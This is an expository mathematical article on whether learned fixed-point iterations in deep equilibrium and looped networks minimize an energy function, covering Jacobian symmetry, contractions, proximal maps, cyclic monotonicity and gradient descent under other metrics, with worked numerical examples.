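# Whether a learned fixed-point iteration minimizes an objective function

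## Networks whose output is a fixed point, and the question about them

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, the rule "halve it and add one" has the fixed point 2, because half of 2 is 1, and adding 1 gives 2. Most neural networks pass data once through a stack of layers, each with its own learned weights, and the last layer gives the answer. Some networks instead apply one learned layer or block of layers repeatedly to its own output until the state settles at a fixed point, and take their answer from that state. The strictest version is the deep equilibrium model. A looser version, the looped model, repeats a block a finite number of times whether or not the state settles. Several recent language models are looped models.

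Many iterative algorithms in machine learning look for the lowest point of some function, much as a marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. A network that settles to a fixed point may be minimizing a function too. Whether it is depends on a few definitions, which one small example can introduce.

### One rule, worked by hand

Write z for the state, which in a real network is a list of thousands of numbers or more, and x for the input. The *update map* f takes the current state and the input to the next state. For now let the state be a single number, leave the input out, and take f(z) = 0.5z + 1. The *fixed point* z* = 2 satisfies f(z*) = z*. The *residual* f(z) − z is the step that the map is about to make, here 1 − 0.5z, and it is zero exactly at the fixed point. Starting from 0, the iteration runs like this:

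| Step | State z | Residual f(z) − z | Energy ¼(z − 2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 0.0156 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |

The last column uses two more terms. The *gradient* of a function that returns a single number is the list of its slopes, one for each coordinate of the state, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. With one coordinate, it is the ordinary derivative. An *energy* is a function of the state whose gradient gives the update. Here E(z) = ¼(z − 2)² is an energy for f because its slope, 0.5z − 1, is the residual with the sign reversed, so each application of f is a step downhill. By convention, low energy is good. Dai and Du (2026), whose tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* treats most of the field in these terms, use the energy to score how badly a candidate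 answer fits the input, and make predictions by looking for a low value.

A *Lyapunov function* is a function of the state that only has to decrease along the iteration until the iteration comes to rest. The distance |z − 2| qualifies because it halves at every step, and (z − 2)⁴ also qualifies, but neither has a slope equal to the update.

The *Jacobian* describes how the update map responds to small changes in the state. In the example it is the derivative, 0.5. With more coordinates, it is a table of the derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each state coordinate. If the state is two numbers and f(z₁, z₂) = (0.5z₁ + 0.2z₂ + 1, 0.5z₂), the rows of the Jacobian are (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.5). The second number influences the first, but not vice versa.

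Any continuous update of a single number has an energy, given by the negative integral of the residual. When an update has two or more coordinates, as in real networks, an energy may not exist. The usual test is whether the Jacobian is symmetric.

Finally, a *contraction* is a map that multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor q below one. In the example q is 0.5, and the map sends 0 and 10 to 1 and 6, which halves the distance between them. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that the iteration converges to it from every start. The iteration converges because each step is at most q times as long as the one before, so the total length of the remaining steps shrinks towards zero. A contraction is continuous, so applying f to the limit gives the limit back, which makes it a fixed point. There can't be a second one, because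 f would leave the distance between the two unchanged, and a contraction must shrink it. After n steps, the distance to z* is at most qⁿ times the initial distance.

Without the fixed factor, a map may not have a fixed point. On the numbers from 1 upwards, the map z → z + 1/z brings every pair of points closer together but has no fixed point, because the shrinking weakens as z grows. Banach's proof uses distances between states throughout and involves no energy.

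### The deep equilibrium model

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from an observation about depth. Other researchers had built deep sequence models in which every layer used the same weights, and these competed with the best models of the time. When the layers share their weights, a deeper network is simply a longer iteration of one map, and Bai and colleagues saw that in trained networks of this sort the state tended towards a fixed point, each further layer adding less than the last. They proposed to skip the layers and go straight to the limit. The layer is a map f(z; x), and the output of the model is the state z* that solves

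z = f(z; x).

Because x enters f at every step, each input has its own fixed point. If f were a contraction and x only set the starting state, every input would lead to the same fixed point and therefore the same output.

The equation defines the fixed point but not how to find it. The simplest solver is plain iteration, which starts from zero and applies f repeatedly until the steps are smaller than some tolerance. Any method for finding a root of the residual also works. At each step, Newton's method moves to the point where the residual's tangent line crosses zero. For f(z) = 0.5z + 1, the residual is itself a straight line, so Newton's method reaches the fixed point, 2, in one step from any starting point, while plain iteration approaches it gradually. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which approximates Newton's without inverting a huge Jacobian at each step. Anderson's method,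 which combines several recent states into the next guess, has since become popular because it takes less computation, according to *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025).

The choice of solver can affect whether the iteration converges, as well as how fast. When Bai and colleagues stacked a weight-tied transformer layer many times, the state tended to oscillate around the fixed point without settling on it, whereas Broyden's method converged steadily to the same point. Broyden's method still needs f to be reasonably well-behaved, and training seems to make f less so. The number of Broyden steps rose gradually from one pass over the data to the next, and Bai and colleagues guess that this may be because training enlarges the Jacobian.

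Training raises a difficulty of its own. To adjust a weight θ, the training algorithm has to know how the output moves when θ moves. In an ordinary network, backpropagation finds this out by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers, and the computer must store what every layer produced. A deep equilibrium model has no stack of layers to go back through, and its solver may be a black box. The fixed-point equation supplies the answer anyway. Turn the 0.5 of the example into a weight, so that f(z; θ) = θz + 1. At the fixed point z* = θz* + 1, and this stays true as θ varies, so both sides must change at the same rate:

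dz*/dθ = z* + θ · dz*/dθ, and therefore dz*/dθ = z*/(1 − θ).

At θ = 0.5, where z* = 2, the derivative is 4. (Solving for z* = 1/(1 − θ) first and then differentiating also gives 4.)

With many coordinates the same reasoning leads to a system of linear equations,

(I − J) · dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian of f at z* and I is the identity matrix. The licence for this step is the *implicit function theorem*. In the form that Blondel, Berthet and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation*, give it, the theorem guarantees that the solution varies smoothly with the weights near z*, provided that f is smooth and I − J is invertible. In one dimension the second proviso only means that the slope of f at z* is not exactly 1. The reason is easy to see for straight lines: the graph of z → z + c runs parallel to the graph of z → z, so it either never meets it or coincides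 with it everywhere.

The formula contains z* but none of the solver's intermediate values, so the memory needed for training does not grow with the number of solver steps. Bai and colleagues trained a medium-sized equilibrium transformer on WikiText-103, a corpus of more than 100 million words. It reached a perplexity of 24.2, compared with 24.3 for a conventional 16-layer model of about the same size. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The equilibrium model used 2.7 gigabytes of memory, and the conventional one used 8.5. However, the equilibrium model took 2.82 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.76 times as long to run inference.

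None of this machinery requires f to have symmetric weights or an energy function. Bai and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier equilibrium networks, which were small and had both.

### Looped models

A looped language model usually has three parts: a few ordinary layers that read the input, a shared block that runs repeatedly, and a few ordinary layers that turn the final state into a prediction. A looped model runs its block for a finite number of steps and decodes whatever state it has reached, while a deep equilibrium model continues until the residual is small (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026, *Solve the Loop*). The looped model therefore has an output even if f has no fixed point. Running an L-layer block K times is the same computation as one pass through K × L layers with repeated weights (*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, 2026), and ordinary backpropagation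 can train the model.

Many looped models settle anyway. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of them for 128 loops and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. In three models this distance shrank quickly, while the state of the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. A model has settled when the state at any given layer stops changing from loop to loop, even though the state still changes from one layer to the next within the shared block.

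*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) shows settling most clearly, though only in one small model trained once. After each loop, Logan compared the model's prediction for the next token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) with its prediction one loop earlier, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The average difference fell from 0.39 at the second loop to 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. The model's error also fell until the eighth loop, then stayed flat through the 32nd, the last loop Logan ran. Half the tokens had settled by about the sixth loop, while about one in ten was still changing at the eighth.

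Whether a looped model settles depends partly on how its developers train it. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. The extra loops raised perplexity by more than 25% when training used backpropagation through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it used backpropagation through only the last two. They say it is still contested whether looped language models should have fixed points at all.

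### What the question is

For a trained network with fixed weights and a fixed input x, is there a function E of the state that decreases with each application of f until the state reaches a fixed point z*? And is z* a minimum of E?

Whether an iteration lowers an energy and whether its fixed point minimizes that energy are separate questions, even when the state is a single number. The map z → 4 − z has the energy (z − 2)², which is lowest at the fixed point 2. Starting from 0, however, the iteration alternates between 4 and 0 forever, and the energy stays at 4. The map z → 2z − 2 has the energy −½(z − 2)², which falls at every step from any start other than 2. But the fixed point 2 is the maximum of this energy, so the iteration moves away from it, going from 2.1 to 2.2, 2.4 and 2.8. Newton's method finds the fixed point of either map in one step, so a deep equilibrium model with a good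 solver could return the maximum of its own energy with a residual close to zero.

The answer also depends heavily on how closely E must relate to f. Requiring the gradient of E to equal the update is a much stronger condition than requiring only that E decrease.

Training minimizes a loss over the network's weights, and computing that loss requires the correct answers. When the trained network runs, its weights are fixed and the correct answer is usually unknown. Every network trained in the ordinary way has a training loss, even if it never iterates, so the existence of this loss doesn't show whether the state updates also minimize an objective.

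### Why descent is the tempting reading

Gradient descent is a fixed-point iteration. To minimize E, it repeats z → z − η · E′(z), where the step size η is a small positive number. The residual of this map is −η · E′(z), which is zero exactly where the slope of E is zero. Its fixed points are therefore the *stationary points* of E, whatever the step size. Blondel and colleagues use this equivalence to differentiate through the solutions of optimization problems, and they do the same with several other standard methods, including versions of gradient descent that respect constraints. Nearly all the fixed-point iterations that someone meets in optimization minimize something.

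Descriptions in the literature sometimes make it easy to assume that a fixed-point iteration minimizes an objective. Dai and Du describe deep equilibrium models as defining a layer by the fixed point of an iterative update, "such as energy minimization". Energy minimization is one such update, but a quick reader could mistake the example for the definition. Elsewhere in the same tutorial, they point out that a network which produces an update directly, with no constraint on its form, need not follow the gradient of any function. Plots can also give the wrong impression. Logan's curve falls smoothly over five orders of magnitude and could be mistaken for a plot of an optimizer's progress.

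These impressions together suggest an inference from convergence to optimization. On this reasoning, if a network's state converges, some quantity must be decreasing along the way. That quantity would be an objective, a score of how good a state is, and a network whose state moves so as to improve a score is optimizing. People who work on AI alignment care about the last step in particular because they worry about *internal search*, meaning computation inside a network that compares candidate states or plans by an objective the network represents. If the inference held, a shrinking residual, which anyone with access to a network's internal states can measure quickly, would be evidence that the network has an objective of its own.

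## When an update is exactly a gradient step

In the strictest sense, an iteration minimizes a function E when every application of f is a step of gradient descent on E:

f(z) = z − η∇E(z),

where ∇E is the gradient of E and η the step size. A trained network comes with an f but no E, so the problem is to tell from f alone whether a suitable E exists. For states of more than one number, the answer lies in the Jacobian J. If the space of states has no holes, E exists exactly when J is symmetric at every state. Symmetry means that output coordinate i responds to state coordinate j exactly as output coordinate j responds to state coordinate i. Chaudhari, Pranav and Moura (2024), in *Gradient Networks*, state the test in this form for neural networks.

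The step size doesn't affect whether E exists, because a gradient step on E with step size η is also a gradient step on ηE with step size 1. We can therefore take η = 1 throughout. Let g(z) = z − f(z), which is the residual with its sign reversed. The update is a gradient step exactly when g is conservative, meaning that g is the gradient of some function.

### Why symmetry decides it

The one-way map f(z₁, z₂) = (0.5z₁ + 0.2z₂ + 1, 0.5z₂) is not a gradient step on any energy E. Such an E would need slope 0.5z₁ − 0.2z₂ − 1 in the first coordinate and 0.5z₂ in the second. The first slope changes at rate −0.2 as z₂ grows, while the second doesn't change as z₁ grows. For a smooth function these rates would have to be equal, because they are the same second derivative of E taken in different orders.

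Any update of the form f(z) = z − ∇E(z) has a symmetric Jacobian J. Differentiating f gives J = I − H, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of E. H is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so J is symmetric too.

For the other direction we have to build E. If an E exists, the difference in E between two states is the slope added up along any path between them. So walk in a straight line from the origin to z and add up g along the way:

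E(z) = ∫₀¹ g(tz) · z dt,

where the dot multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. To check that this works, differentiate with respect to zᵢ:

∂E/∂zᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ gᵢ(tz) + Σⱼ t zⱼ (∂gⱼ/∂zᵢ)(tz) ] dt.

If J is symmetric, so is the Jacobian of g, so ∂gᵢ/∂zⱼ can replace ∂gⱼ/∂zᵢ. The bracket is then the derivative of t·gᵢ(tz) with respect to t, and the integral equals gᵢ(z). This holds for every i, so ∇E = g. For the rule f(z) = 0.5z + 1, the formula gives ¼z² − z, which is the energy ¼(z − 2)² minus 1.

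*Input Convex Gradient Networks* also proves the result, using differential forms, and *5.7 Vector Fields that are Gradients or Curls*, a page of University of Toronto course notes, proves it by applying Stokes' theorem to a triangle. The notes also prove a version that needs no derivatives of g: a continuous field is a gradient exactly when its line integral around every closed loop is zero.

If the domain has a hole, a field can have a symmetric Jacobian everywhere without being a gradient. An example is the field (−z₂, z₁)/(z₁² + z₂²) on the plane without its origin. It always points along the circle through z, so it integrates to 2π over each counterclockwise lap, whereas a gradient integrates to zero around any closed loop. Locally, the field is the gradient of the angle around the origin, but that angle increases by 2π with each lap, so it can't be defined as a single smooth function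 on the whole domain. Most networks accept any list of numbers as a state, so this exception rarely matters for them.

Corners in f do not by themselves prevent it from being a gradient. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has no derivative at zero. ReLU still has an antiderivative, ½max(0, z)², and Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a function only has to have an antiderivative to be a gradient.

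For a state with n coordinates, a symmetric Jacobian must satisfy n(n − 1)/2 equations at every state, which is 499,500 equations when n is 1,000. Chaudhari and colleagues call it "highly unlikely" that an arbitrary network is the gradient of anything, and *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary feedforward networks. *Backpropagation as Physical Relaxation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the activations of all the layers of a feedforward network form one long state. Each layer directly influences only the next, so the Jacobian has entries on only one side of its diagonal, and no energy can generate the dynamics. Training could still push a network towards symmetry, so whether a trained network is symmetric has to be measured.

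An asymmetric Jacobian rules out gradient descent only under the standard inner product. The update may still lower some function, or it may be a gradient step under another inner product, since the gradient depends on which one is chosen, as *Frame Soft Shrinkage as Proximity Operator* (2019) notes.

### Two contractions that differ by one sign

Linear maps f(z) = Wz + b show the difference most plainly, since their Jacobian is the matrix W at every state. If W is symmetric, the straight-line formula gives

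E(z) = ½ z · (I − W)z − b · z.

Take b = 0 and let W have rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Then E = ¼z₁² + ¼z₂² − 0.4z₁z₂, whose graph forms a long valley along the diagonal z₁ = z₂. Each step multiplies the state's component along the valley by 0.9 and its component across the valley by 0.1.

Now change one sign, so that the rows are (0.5, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). This W turns every state by 38.7 degrees about the origin and multiplies its length by √0.41, or about 0.64. Starting both maps from (1, 0) gives:

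| Step | Symmetric map: state | Distance to fixed point | Rotating map: state | Distance to fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.640 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.640 |
| 2 | (0.41, 0.4) | 0.573 | (0.09, 0.4) | 0.410 |
| 3 | (0.365, 0.364) | 0.515 | (−0.115, 0.236) | 0.263 |
| 4 | (0.328, 0.328) | 0.464 | (−0.152, 0.072) | 0.168 |

Both maps are contractions and both converge to the origin. The rotating map converges faster, and it is the one without an energy. Its W is not symmetric, which already settles the matter, but a walk around the unit circle shows what goes wrong. For the rotating map,

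g(z) = (0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂, −0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂).

At the point (cos t, sin t), the direction of the walk is (−sin t, cos t). The dot product of this direction with g is −0.4(sin²t + cos²t) = −0.4, because the terms with 0.5 cancel. This value is the same at every point, so the integral around the full circle is −0.8π, or about −2.51. If g were the gradient of E, the integral would be zero, because it would equal the change in E over a walk that ends where it began.

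The straight-line formula returns a function even when the test fails. For the rotating map, it returns ¼(z₁² + z₂²), whose gradient, (0.5z₁, 0.5z₂), lacks the two terms with coefficient 0.4. A similar problem arose in image restoration. Romano, Elad and Milanfar proposed recovering damaged images with a denoiser f, a function that removes noise from an image, and wrote down the objective ½ z · (z − f(z)). The straight-line formula gives exactly this objective when the denoiser's output scales in proportion to its input. They took the objective's gradient to be z − f(z) and built their algorithms on that.

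Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, noticed that with many practical denoisers the algorithms did not minimize the objective. The gradient is really

z − ½f(z) − ½Jᵀz,

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. For denoisers that scale in this way, it equals z − f(z) only if J is symmetric, and several widely used denoisers, some of them learned, have asymmetric Jacobians. Nor would a cleverer objective help, since Reehorst and Schniter proved by the symmetry test that no function has the gradient z − f(z) when J is asymmetric. The algorithms restored images very well all the same.

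### When the energy actually falls

If the Jacobian is symmetric, each step follows the negative gradient of E. A step that is too long can still overshoot the minimum and increase E.

How long is too long depends on the eigenvalues of J, the factors by which J stretches the directions that it does not turn. Since J = I − H, a direction with eigenvalue λ is one in which E has curvature 1 − λ. Write r for the residual, which equals −∇E(z). Taylor's theorem gives

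E(z + r) = E(z) − |r|² + ½ r · Hr,

with H evaluated somewhere between z and z + r. Suppose that every eigenvalue of J, at every state, is at least −1 + m for some positive margin m. Then no curvature exceeds 2 − m, the last term is at most (1 − m/2)|r|², and

E(f(z)) ≤ E(z) − (m/2)|r|².

So E falls at every step until the residual is zero. For f(z) = 0.5z + 1, the margin is 1.5 and the first step from 0 has length 1, so E should drop by at least 0.75. It drops by exactly that, from 1 to 0.25. If E also has a lower bound, the drops cannot add up to more than the initial gap between E and that bound, so the residual must approach zero.

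Two examples show why the margin is needed. The map f(z) = −z, a gradient step on E = z², has an eigenvalue of exactly −1 and cycles at constant energy, as z → 4 − z did. The map f(z) = −1.5z is a gradient step on E = 1.25z². Starting from z = 1, it gives −1.5 and then 2.25, and E grows by a factor of 2.25 at each step. Both energies are bowl-shaped, with their minimum at the fixed point. Halving the step size makes both maps converge. The first reaches 0 in one step, and the second becomes z → −0.25z.

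In the limit of infinitely small gradient steps, the state follows dz/dt = −∇E(z), and E changes at the rate −|dz/dt|², which is never positive, whatever the curvature. *Differential equations as models of deep neural networks* (2019) derives this for continuous-time networks, where symmetry alone guarantees that the energy never rises.

If an eigenvalue λ exceeds 1, E has negative curvature 1 − λ along the corresponding eigenvector, so the fixed point is not a minimum. For example, f(z₁, z₂) = (0.5z₁, 1.5z₂) is a gradient step on ¼z₁² − ¼z₂², which has a saddle at the origin. The iteration converges to the saddle if it starts at (1, 0). If it starts at (1, 0.001), it approaches the saddle at first, but the second coordinate grows by half at each step and exceeds 3 after 20 steps. If every eigenvalue exceeds 1, the fixed point is a maximum.

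| Eigenvalue λ of J at the fixed point | Shape of E in that direction | Plain iteration close to the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | bends down | moves away |
| between 0 and 1 | bends up | approaches from one side |
| between −1 and 0 | bends up | overshoots, but closes in |
| below −1 | bends up | overshoots and moves away |

(At exactly 1 the eigenvalue doesn't decide. Both z − z³ and z + z³ have slope 1 at their fixed point 0, which is a minimum of the energy in one case and a maximum in the other.)

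None of these problems arises for a contraction with a symmetric Jacobian. The Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −q and q for some q below one, so the curvature of E lies between 1 − q and 1 + q everywhere. E is therefore convex, with a single minimum at the fixed point, and it decreases at every step from any starting point. For such a map, it is correct to infer optimization from convergence, in the sense that the iteration descends E. The rotating map falls outside this case because its Jacobian is not symmetric.

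### Updates that solve a small minimization problem

Some updates minimize more directly, by solving an optimization problem each time they run. Given a function φ, called the penalty, its *proximal map* sends y to the point x that minimizes

φ(x) + ½|x − y|².

The proximal map returns a point x that balances a low penalty φ(x) against staying close to y. If several points tie, it may return any of them. For φ(x) = |x| on the number line, the map moves y towards zero by 1, or all the way to zero if y is closer than that. Repeating it from 3 gives 2, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The rule f(z) = 0.5z + 1 is also a proximal map, with φ(x) = ½(x − 2)².

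Applying a proximal map f never raises φ. The point f(y) minimizes φ(x) + ½|x − y|² over x, and this expression equals φ(y) at x = y, so φ(f(y)) + ½|f(y) − y|² ≤ φ(y). If φ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never goes below the graph, then the fixed points of f are exactly the minimizers of φ (Combettes, 2018, *Monotone Operator Theory in Convex Optimization*).

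For convex φ, the proximal map f is also a gradient step on the *Moreau envelope* of φ. The envelope E(y) is the minimum of φ(x) + ½|x − y|² over x, and its gradient is y − f(y). For φ(x) = ½(x − 2)², the envelope is ¼(y − 2)², which is the energy of f(z) = 0.5z + 1. A single update can therefore have more than one objective, since φ and E are different functions with the same minimizer.

Which maps are proximal? The question has become practical because, as Tan, Mukherjee and Tang (2025), in *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers*, describe, engineers now take algorithms designed around proximal maps and put a learned denoiser in the proximal map's place. Jean-Jacques Moreau answered it for convex penalties in the 1960s. A map f is the proximal map of a convex φ exactly when two conditions hold together (leaving aside some technicalities about φ):

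- f is *nonexpansive*, so that it never increases the distance between two points;
- f is the gradient of a convex function ψ, or, where ψ has a corner, one of its slopes there.

A smooth f is the proximal map of a convex function exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, with all eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The symmetric map in the table above meets this condition, since its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. The rotating map does not, because it is nonexpansive but is not the gradient of any function. The map f(z) = −z is a gradient step but not a proximal map, because the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are all −1.

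Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *A characterization of proximity operators*, found what happens when φ need not be convex: the first condition simply drops out. Any gradient of a convex function is the proximal map of some penalty. For smooth maps on a convex domain, the test is a symmetric Jacobian without negative eigenvalues. They also give a formula that recovers the penalty from ψ,

φ(f(y)) = y · f(y) − ½|f(y)|² − ψ(y).

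The function f(y) = 1.5y is the gradient of ψ(y) = ¾y². The formula gives φ(x) = −x²/6, and x = 1.5y minimizes −x²/6 + ½(x − y)². Every step therefore solves its minimization problem exactly, but the iteration diverges from any nonzero starting point, and its only fixed point, 0, is the maximum of φ.

When a penalty is not convex, the fixed points of its proximal map are not necessarily its minimizers, as Lauga and Vaiter (2026) warn in *Characterizations of inexact proximal operators*. They mention the minimax concave penalty, common in statistics, which rises from zero and then levels off. Its proximal map leaves every point far out on the plateau unchanged, even though the penalty is highest there.

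Lauga and Vaiter mainly study maps that are only close to proximal, as a learned map would be. Being close to proximal does not guarantee that a map has a fixed point. For example, the proximal map of a constant penalty is f(y) = y, for which every point is fixed, but changing it to f(y) = y + 0.001 leaves no fixed points. Lauga and Vaiter consider six kinds of approximation, and they could prove in general that a fixed point lies near a minimizer for only three of them, and only when the penalty is convex.

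The characterization can also show that an update resembling a proximal map is not one. In signal processing, "social sparsity" rules shrink each coefficient by an amount that depends on the coefficients in a window around it, and they had worked well in practice. Gribonval and Nikolova proved that two such rules are generally not the proximal map of any penalty, convex or not. The exception is when the windows form separate groups. When windows overlap, one coefficient's window can contain a large value that its neighbour's window does not. The two coefficients then affect each other by different amounts, so the Jacobian is asymmetric.

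### A test that needs no derivatives

Whether f is the gradient of a convex function can also be tested from states and outputs alone. Rockafellar (1966), in *Characterization of the Subdifferentials of Convex Functions*, introduced the condition. Pick any finite list of states x₁, …, xₙ, with outputs yᵢ = f(xᵢ), and arrange them in a ring so that x₁ follows xₙ. The map is *cyclically monotone* if, for every such list,

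Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) ≥ 0.

*60 years of cyclic monotonicity* (De Pascale, Kausamo and Wyczesany, 2023) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. An update is cyclically monotone if no reshuffling of its outputs among the states reduces the sum of squared distances between each state and the output assigned to it.

Suppose five states lie at the corners of a regular pentagon with radius 1. The rotating map sends each corner to an output 38.7 degrees further round. The next corner is 72 degrees round, so the output is 33.3 degrees short of it and nearer to it than to the original corner. Pairing each output with the next corner instead of its own therefore lowers the total squared distance between corners and outputs from 2.05 to 1.70. If the map were the gradient of a convex function, no re-pairing could lower this total, so the rotating map is not such a gradient.

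*Relaxation systems and cyclic monotonicity* (Chaffey, van Waarde and Sepulchre, 2023) reports a criterion due to Edgar Asplund for maps that rotate the plane by a fixed angle, with or without shrinking. Such a map passes the test on every list of n states exactly when the angle is at most 180/n degrees. The limit is 45 degrees for four states and 36 for five, so a map that rotates by 38.7 degrees passes on every list of four but fails on some list of five. A quarter-turn passes on every pair of states but fails on the three states (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), an example given in *Lectures on maximal monotone operators*.

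The ring of states is a coarse version of the walk around a circle. For the rotating map and a regular polygon with n corners, the sum in the definition is 0.4 at n = 4 and −0.17 at n = 5, and as n grows it approaches −0.8π, the same total as before. Rockafellar described the condition as a discrete substitute for two classical ones, vanishing loop integrals and upward curvature. The proof even rebuilds the convex function in the manner of the straight-line formula. Fix a starting state x₀, with output y₀, and define

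ψ(x) = the largest possible value of y₀ · (x₁ − x₀) + y₁ · (x₂ − x₁) + … + yₙ · (x − xₙ),

over all finite chains of states from x₀ to x. Cyclic monotonicity keeps this from growing without limit, since otherwise one could go round a profitable loop again and again.

The test also requires convexity, so it rejects some maps that are gradients. For example, f(z) = −z is a gradient but fails on the pair 1 and −1, where swapping the two outputs is enough to show the failure. If f never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, the test can be applied to f(z) + Lz instead, which is the gradient of a convex function exactly when f is the gradient of some function, convex or not. For a contraction, adding z is enough. However, this addition also makes rotation harder to detect. The rotating map plus z turns the plane by only 14.9 degrees, and by Asplund's criterion the test needs 13 states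 to detect that rotation.

In 1966 Rockafellar thought it plausible, though he had not looked into it seriously, that lists of n + 1 states would always be enough in a space of n dimensions. The rotating map is a counterexample, since it acts on the plane and passes with both three and four states. For any given number of states, a map that rotates the plane by a small enough angle will pass. A single failing list proves that a trained network's map is not a gradient of the kind tested, but no number of passing lists proves that it is.

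## Looser senses of minimizing, and which of them are empty

An update that fails the symmetry test may still minimize something, partly because the test depends on the units of the coordinates. For example, the map whose matrix W has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5) is symmetric. If we record the second coordinate in units half as large, its values double, and the matrix of the same process has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.5), which is not symmetric. The coordinates of a network's state have no natural units, so it would be odd for the choice of units to determine whether the network minimizes anything.

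A looser definition should therefore allow for a change of coordinates, and it must be looser still to include standard methods such as Newton's method and momentum. It is hard to decide how loose to make it, because under a loose enough definition every iteration that converges minimizes something, and calling it a minimizer then means only that it converges.

### Descent under another metric

Let f(z) = Wz, where W has rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0, 0.2). W is not symmetric, so f is not a gradient step on any function. It does act very simply in two directions, though: it halves (1, 0), and it multiplies (1, −1) by 0.2. To use this, describe the state by u = z₁ + z₂ and v = z₂. Each application of f then replaces u by 0.5u and v by 0.2v, which is ordinary gradient descent in u and v, with step size 1, on

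E = ¼u² + 0.4v².

In the old coordinates, E is ¼(z₁ + z₂)² + 0.4z₂², and the squared length u² + v² is z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + 2z₂². The latter equals z · Gz, where G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Such a rule for measuring lengths and angles is a *metric*. Its matrix G must be symmetric and positive definite, which means that z · Gz is positive for every z except zero, and it may vary from state to state. Under the metric G, the direction of steepest descent is −G⁻¹∇E, and the update is

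f(z) = z − G⁻¹∇E(z).

This is usually called *preconditioned* gradient descent. At z = (1, 1), for example, ∇E is (1, 1.8) and G⁻¹∇E is (0.2, 0.8), so the step goes to (0.8, 0.2), which equals Wz. E falls from 1.4 to 0.266.

In *Gradient flows for bounded linear evolution equations*, Renger and Schindler (2021) settled which linear systems allow this. They work with flows, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the state follows dz/dt = f(z) − z. Setting aside some technicalities, a linear flow is a gradient flow in some metric exactly when its matrix is real diagonalisable, meaning that it has a full set of directions that it only scales, by real factors. All symmetric matrices have this property, and so do many others. The proof constructs the metric and a quadratic energy, which for W are the G and E above. Renger and Schindler admit that the result may look unnatural, and they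 claim only that such a pair exists, not that it is unique.

More than one energy fits the same update. If the u² terms in both the energy and the metric are multiplied by any positive number α, and the v² terms by any positive β, the update stays the same, but the ranking of states can change. The state (1, 0) has energy 0.25α, and (1, −1) has energy 0.4β. The first state has lower energy when α = β = 1, but the second does when α = 2 and β = 1, so the update alone does not determine which state ranks as better. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) describes the same ambiguity in systems whose members move towards agreement.

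### When the state spirals

A metric has to cover the fixed point as well as the states around it. Suppose that near z* the update has the form z − G(z)⁻¹∇E(z), where G varies smoothly. The gradient of E is zero at z*, so differentiating there gives

J = I − G⁻¹H,

where H is the Hessian of E at z*. G⁻¹H has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix G^(−1/2) H G^(−1/2), so they are all real, and J has only real eigenvalues as well. A single complex pair in the Jacobian at the fixed point therefore rules out every smooth metric there, whatever E may be. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proves this for flows. Complex eigenvalues make nearby states spiral. The rotating map has the eigenvalues 0.5 ± 0.4i, so no change of metric can turn it into gradient descent around its fixed point.

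Away from the fixed point, almost any dynamics can be gradient descent in some metric. A *strict* Lyapunov function for a flow decreases along the flow at every state that is not at rest. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function*, proved that any flow with such a function E is the gradient flow of E in some metric, on the set of states that are not at rest. Steepest descent runs perpendicular to the level surfaces of E, and the metric determines which directions are perpendicular. So at each state they choose a metric that makes the flow's direction perpendicular to the level surface, and adjust its length to match the rate at which E falls.

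The flow of the rotating map lowers E = ½|z|², so the theorem applies to it. If vectors tangent to the circles around the origin keep their ordinary length, the construction gives the metric with rows (2.64, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) at the state (1, 0), and the metric with rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 2.64) at (0, 1). The metric depends only on the direction from the origin, so it takes these same two values arbitrarily close to the origin, and no choice of matrix there can make it continuous.

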